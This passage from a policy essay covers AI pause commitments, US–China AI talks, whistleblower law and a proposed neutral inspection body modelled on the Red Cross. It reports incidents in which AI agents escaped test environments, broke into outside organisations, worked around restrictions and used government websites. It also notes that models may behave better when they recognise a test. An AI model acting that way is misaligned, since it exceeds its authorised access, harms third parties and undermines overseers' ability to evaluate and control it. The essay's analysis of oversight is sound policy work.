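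Amodei's rivals have been more willing to praise the idea than to adopt it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. The day before the second essay, however, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute's index had earlier found that the leading companies would support a pause only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

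Critics have attacked the plan's author as much as its content. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. A leader has an interest in a rule that preserves the current ranking. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's second set of proposals.

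This objection is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it does not show that the rules are bad. A state with the strongest army also gains from some of the laws of war. A better test of Amodei's sincerity is whether Anthropic accepts limits that would make it lose its lead, and a six-week delay is too short to settle that.

### What the United States and China have agreed

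The American government has so far preferred voluntary promises at home. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. The accord may be more useful than that summary suggests, because Amodei says it encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But it still relies on voluntary promises, as the 2023 commitments did.

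Days earlier, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

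Neither country promised to limit its AI development, so there is no promise yet for reciprocity to enforce. The channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, the victim's government would have to decide whether it was an attack, an accident or the work of criminals. An incident channel, like the Swiss channel in the Second World War, could let the accused government answer before the other side retaliates, if officials use it quickly and believe what they hear.

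The two leaders seem to estimate P differently. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report, contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said the technology must develop under human control. These statements are weak evidence of what either man believes. A leader who wants to win the race could talk about human control to slow the other side down, and one who fears AI could play down the danger to reassure investors. But if Trump means what he says, his government is closer to the second row of the table, where monitoring cannot help.

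Amodei wants Washington to negotiate with Beijing while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. The controls make it harder for China to win a race, which lowers the risk for the United States if an agreement fails. They also make it harder for China to answer an American violation with a giant training run, so a cap that relied on reciprocity might protect China as poorly as the gas ban protected countries without gas. Chinese negotiators might ask for more chips, or for much stronger verification, before accepting a cap.

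### What broken promises have cost

Investors have shown little sign of punishing Anthropic. On 19 November 2026, the day after the statement against it, the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest share offering on record (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The shares briefly fell below their offer price the following week, but rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and his proposals for a law. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors will always punish a company for slowing down.

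Customers do not seem to have left either. Karpf wrote in September, seven months after the policy change, that Anthropic had just been profitable for two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI commercially. Customers choose a model mainly for what it can do, so a broken safety promise might have cost Anthropic some sales without anyone noticing. The clearest case of a customer punishing Anthropic was for keeping a limit. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model, and Anthropic lost the contract when it refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

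Voters can punish developers only through laws. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This gives some promises legal force. But California lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so a company could legally weaken a promise before it has to keep it. The fine is also tiny compared with the sums investors are offering.

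Staff have probably done more than anyone else to punish AI developers for breaking commitments. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that a team working on how to control superintelligent AI would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that. Both of the team's leaders resigned that month, and one, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI lost respected researchers to a competitor, but it disbanded the team and kept growing.

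Amodei considers this kind of pressure powerful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has a stake in believing this, but the early history of safety frameworks partly supports him, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months of Anthropic's. Competition for staff and good publicity seems able to spread safety practices that don't burden a company too heavily, but it did not stop these three companies from weakening their promises to pause.

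Punishing a developer is difficult partly because people who want to do so have few better places to go. Anthropic still had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index after it dropped its promise, so a customer or engineer who left in protest would probably end up with a lower-rated company. Critics also singled out Anthropic in a statement because it presents itself as the safe developer, while companies that promised little attracted no such statement. Rivals may conclude that they can best protect their reputations by promising less.

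## Professional duty and neutral intermediaries in AI

The researchers who left OpenAI over its broken promise acted as individuals, and their employer replaced them. Army officers, by contrast, belong to a profession that controls who joins it, teaches its members what they must not do, and can punish them for doing it. If AI research were such a profession, researchers might refuse dangerous work that no inspector would see.

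### Whether AI research is a profession

An army decides who becomes an officer, much as medical boards decide who may practise medicine. But anyone a developer hires can help train a frontier model, without a licence or an oath. American engineering boards tried to license software engineers. They introduced a national exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

Most frontier researchers have studied computer science, mathematics or physics, often to doctoral level. Their training gives them common methods but no agreed list of things they must not build.

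AI researchers have no legal duty to refuse risky work. A soldier who obeys a plainly criminal order can go to prison, so he has a strong reason to refuse and a legal defence if he does. A researcher who declines to start a risky training run has no similar law to cite, and most American employers can dismiss him for almost any reason. Professional discipline is weak too. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large international society, can expel members who break its code of ethics, but people can work at a frontier developer without joining.

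Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without any of this. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading American biologists publicly asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the dangers better. Biologists largely complied until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, which replaced the pause with safety guidelines. But Berg's group was asking for a pause of only months. The work had little commercial value yet, and a biologist who ignored the request risked losing government grants. Frontier AI researchers work for companies that pay them partly in shares, and a long pause could make those shares worth much less.

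### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The number of signatories passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

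The signatories know better than most people how close their employers are to automating AI research, so their concern is useful evidence of danger. It is much weaker evidence of professional restraint, because signing did not commit anyone to refuse any work. The statement says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is a reason to wait for governments. Signing was also fairly safe, since Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

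Staff have opposed their employers more directly over military work. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. A year later nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. At the time, both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over the work that Anthropic had refused to do on the Pentagon's terms.

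A stronger letter could contain a conditional pledge, in which each signatory promises to stop a named kind of research once, say, 60% of the people doing it at every leading developer have promised the same. Nobody would then have to fear stopping alone. But the threat of a strike weakens as AI takes over more of the research, because a developer could carry on with fewer people.

### Legal protection for people who report

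Often only a developer's staff can see that it is breaking a rule. Armies have treated such witnesses badly. Joseph Darby, the soldier who gave investigators the photographs from Abu Ghraib, had expected to remain anonymous, but Donald Rumsfeld named him at a televised hearing. AI developers have also discouraged staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise in writing never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox published the terms.

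California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

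The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while training a model may not qualify. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Act does not protect employees who go to the press. California's general whistleblower law covers every employee, but only when they report suspected violations of the law, and much dangerous AI research is legal.

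The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it applies to contractors and former staff as well as employees. If a worker suffers after making a report, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. Workers may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law, so it would do little for a researcher in San Francisco, and most frontier researchers work in the United States or Britain.

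### What Anthropic reported about its own models

The developers themselves made the main incident disclosures of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, and by 24 July it had found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) on 30 July.

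Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking, but the earliest of these cases dated from April. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. This weakens one of the better arguments for incident-reporting rules, that victims may expose a developer that stays silent.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found it while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and was preparing to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the test instructions told the models that they had no internet access. In September it concluded instead that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and had acted recklessly. Anthropic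 had warned in July that its understanding might change, so the revision does not show bad faith. But without METR's investigation, the January case might have gone unnoticed for longer.

A third disclosure followed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases in which the company's models had worked around restrictions or submitted a form on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, and said the cases it had found so far had little real-world impact.

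After these incidents, Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also asked outside testers to follow new rules, because the July cases all happened in an environment built by another company. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October. The White House told AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

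Self-reporting therefore gave outsiders new facts and led to some burdensome changes. But outsiders cannot tell a developer that hides such cases from one that has none. The disclosures also led the European Commission to question Anthropic and OpenAI, which a silent company would have avoided. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so these cases probably would not have qualified.

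American pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could fine them or suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have been able to report to NASA, which removes their names and circulates the lessons. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

### Who could be the neutral intermediary

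A neutral intermediary in AI would need access to developers and the trust of their rivals, including those in the other country. The table compares the main candidates. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce.

| Candidate | Who pays | Whose consent it needs | What it may publish | Trust among rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | The developer's, for unreleased models | Its research, and test results within the terms of access | Works with American developers; China has less reason to trust it |
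| CAISI | American government | The developer's, for unreleased models | What the government and its agreements allow | Works with American developers; China sees a rival's agency |
| METR | Donors, including the UK institute, and a small EU contract | The developer's | Its conclusions, but developers can remove confidential evidence | Has worked with five American companies |
| Apollo Research, a London testing group | Founded with philanthropic grants | The developer's, for unreleased models | Its research; some results appear in developers' own reports | Has worked with American developers |
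| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the British government | No developer's, because it relies on available research | All its findings | Includes experts from both countries |
| Unofficial US–China dialogues | Mostly foundations and universities | The participants', and in practice Beijing's tolerance | Statements the participants agree on | Enough for both sides to attend |

The bodies that get inside developers are all Western, and those that include both countries have no inside access.

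Government institutes have the most resources but are the least neutral. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the commerce department presented the results as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download those models. The British institute is less obviously a competitor. Testers can also cause incidents. In August 2026 the British institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

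The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is closer to a scientific review than an inspection. Some thirty countries, including China, nominated experts to its advisory panel. The United States did not back the second edition, published in February 2026. The unofficial dialogues have produced more specific agreements. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, but they had no way to check whether developers complied.

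METR's work is the closest thing in AI so far to a prison visit. In an early 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. METR gave each company a private report, and the company decided which non-public evidence METR could use in the public one. A company could also leave the pilot without METR disclosing it, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

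METR later went further at Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks from August and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described this as "employee-like access". METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster.

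The public still learned something new from this access. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it wrote that an overall speedup of more than two seemed plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

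### A design modelled on prisoner visits

In one hypothetical design, American and Chinese developers agree to admit visitors from a small organisation in Switzerland or Singapore. Governments and foundations in several countries pay for the organisation's first ten years in advance, and it accepts no money or free computing from developers.

1. **Access.** Before the first visit, the developer accepts five conditions based on the ICRC's. It lists all its large models, including unreleased ones. It lets the visitors test any of them, read the safety and training records, interview staff of their choice in private, and come back.
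2. **Private findings.** The visitors report to the chief executive and the board, then return within 60 days to see what has changed. They read records on the developer's own computers and take no files away.
3. **A short public notice.** After each visit, the organisation announces only whether the developer met all five conditions. It never declares a developer safe.
4. **Agreed grounds for going public.** The organisation publishes its concerns if a developer refuses a condition for 60 days, leaves a grave danger uncorrected for 60 days, repeats a serious violation, or quotes the findings selectively. If outsiders are in immediate danger, it warns the governments concerned the same day.
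5. **Incident warnings.** Members report incidents to the organisation, which passes them on to the other members without names or details that would help an attacker.

The warnings are the service most likely to attract rival developers. Anthropic found its first three cases within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, although the evidence had been in its records for months. If another developer had found a similar case in February and circulated a warning, Anthropic might have checked its test environments before the incidents that began in April.

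Visits would also support reciprocity. If each visit had a one in five chance of exposing a hidden violation, four visits a year would have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, chance of exposing it. If each round of the game lasts a year, that is far more than the 11% needed in the original repeated game. But a rival would not learn of a violation that the developer corrected in time, so the rival's chance of finding out would be lower than 59%. In the race with a large prize, even certain detection would not be enough.

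### How the design would cope with the ICRC's failures

The SS staged a Red Cross visit to Theresienstadt and received a favourable report. A developer could similarly coach its staff or delete records, and a model might behave better when it recognised a test. Private interviews would make it harder to mislead visitors. The ban on favourable verdicts would limit the damage if they were still fooled, although a company could still advertise that it had met all five conditions.

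Iraq hid prisoners from the ICRC, and a developer could similarly leave a model off the list it gives visitors. Families and fellow captives can report a missing prisoner, but perhaps nobody outside a small team would know about an unlisted model. Visitors could compare the list with chip purchases and electricity bills, which might expose a very large training run but not a small one.

In 1942 the ICRC stayed silent partly to protect its work for prisoners of war. An organisation visiting eight AI developers would face similar pressure if it found something terrible at one of them, because the other seven might stop cooperating if it made a public accusation. Agreed grounds for speaking publicly would help, because its leaders would have to break their own rules to stay silent. But they would still have to judge whether a finding counted as a grave danger, and fear of the consequences could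 lead them to decide that it didn't.

The design offers no good remedy when a government refuses all visits, as North Korea did and Russia has since 2024. The organisation could announce that a developer it knew about had refused, but it could not visit a secret military project or even be sure that one existed.

Guards at Abu Ghraib kept abusing prisoners after the ICRC complained privately. Delay could be more dangerous in AI. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in 60 days as it previously did in about four months. A shorter deadline would be safer, but it might not give developers time to fix difficult problems.

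Visitors who know several rivals' secrets would also be attractive targets. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its systems that year, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) explained in February that it has six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. If visitors took no files away, the risk of theft would fall, but they would still remember the secrets, and some might later want jobs at a developer.

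### Dependence, secrecy and a short record

Testers depend on the companies that give them access. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses a lot of free computing from them. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of its pilot, including the option to leave quietly. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a review released in October 2026, though it removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

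Some evidence counts against the fear that testers will become too friendly. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and three months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. But this is one company with a strong interest in looking open, and a company that would punish criticism may never invite testers at all. Laws could make testers less dependent on invitations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the legislation Amodei proposed in November would put evaluators with employee-like access inside frontier developers. These evaluators could criticise a company without risking their next invitation, though an American law would not give them access to Chinese companies.

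The objection to secrecy is harder to answer. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that researchers do not yet have settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If testers publish only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell whether they investigated well, and developers can choose lenient testers. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that published evidence is the main way rival companies learn from each other's safety work, and that it lets independent scientists help set standards.

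Confidentiality is less suitable for AI than for prisons because AI evidence is harder to interpret. An ICRC delegate who sees a beaten prisoner knows that something is wrong, and so does the commander who receives the report, but two competent researchers can read the same AI test and disagree about whether it shows any danger. The visiting organisation should therefore publish its methods and as much evidence as it can without revealing a company's secrets. It could keep quiet about particular companies' violations while those companies correct them. That compromise would still protect some violators, so it is worth accepting only if developers would otherwise let nobody in.

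No AI body has the ICRC's long record or its place in the Geneva Conventions, but the ICRC also began without them. It started in 1863 as a committee of five citizens of Geneva. Its delegates visited hundreds of prison camps in the First World War without a treaty right to enter them, and gained a firm legal right only in 1949. An AI body would probably have much less time to earn trust. It could begin with incident warnings, which require developers to reveal less than visits do. It would also need Chinese scientists among its founders, because Beijing would have good reason to regard a body whose first members were all American companies as another American institution.
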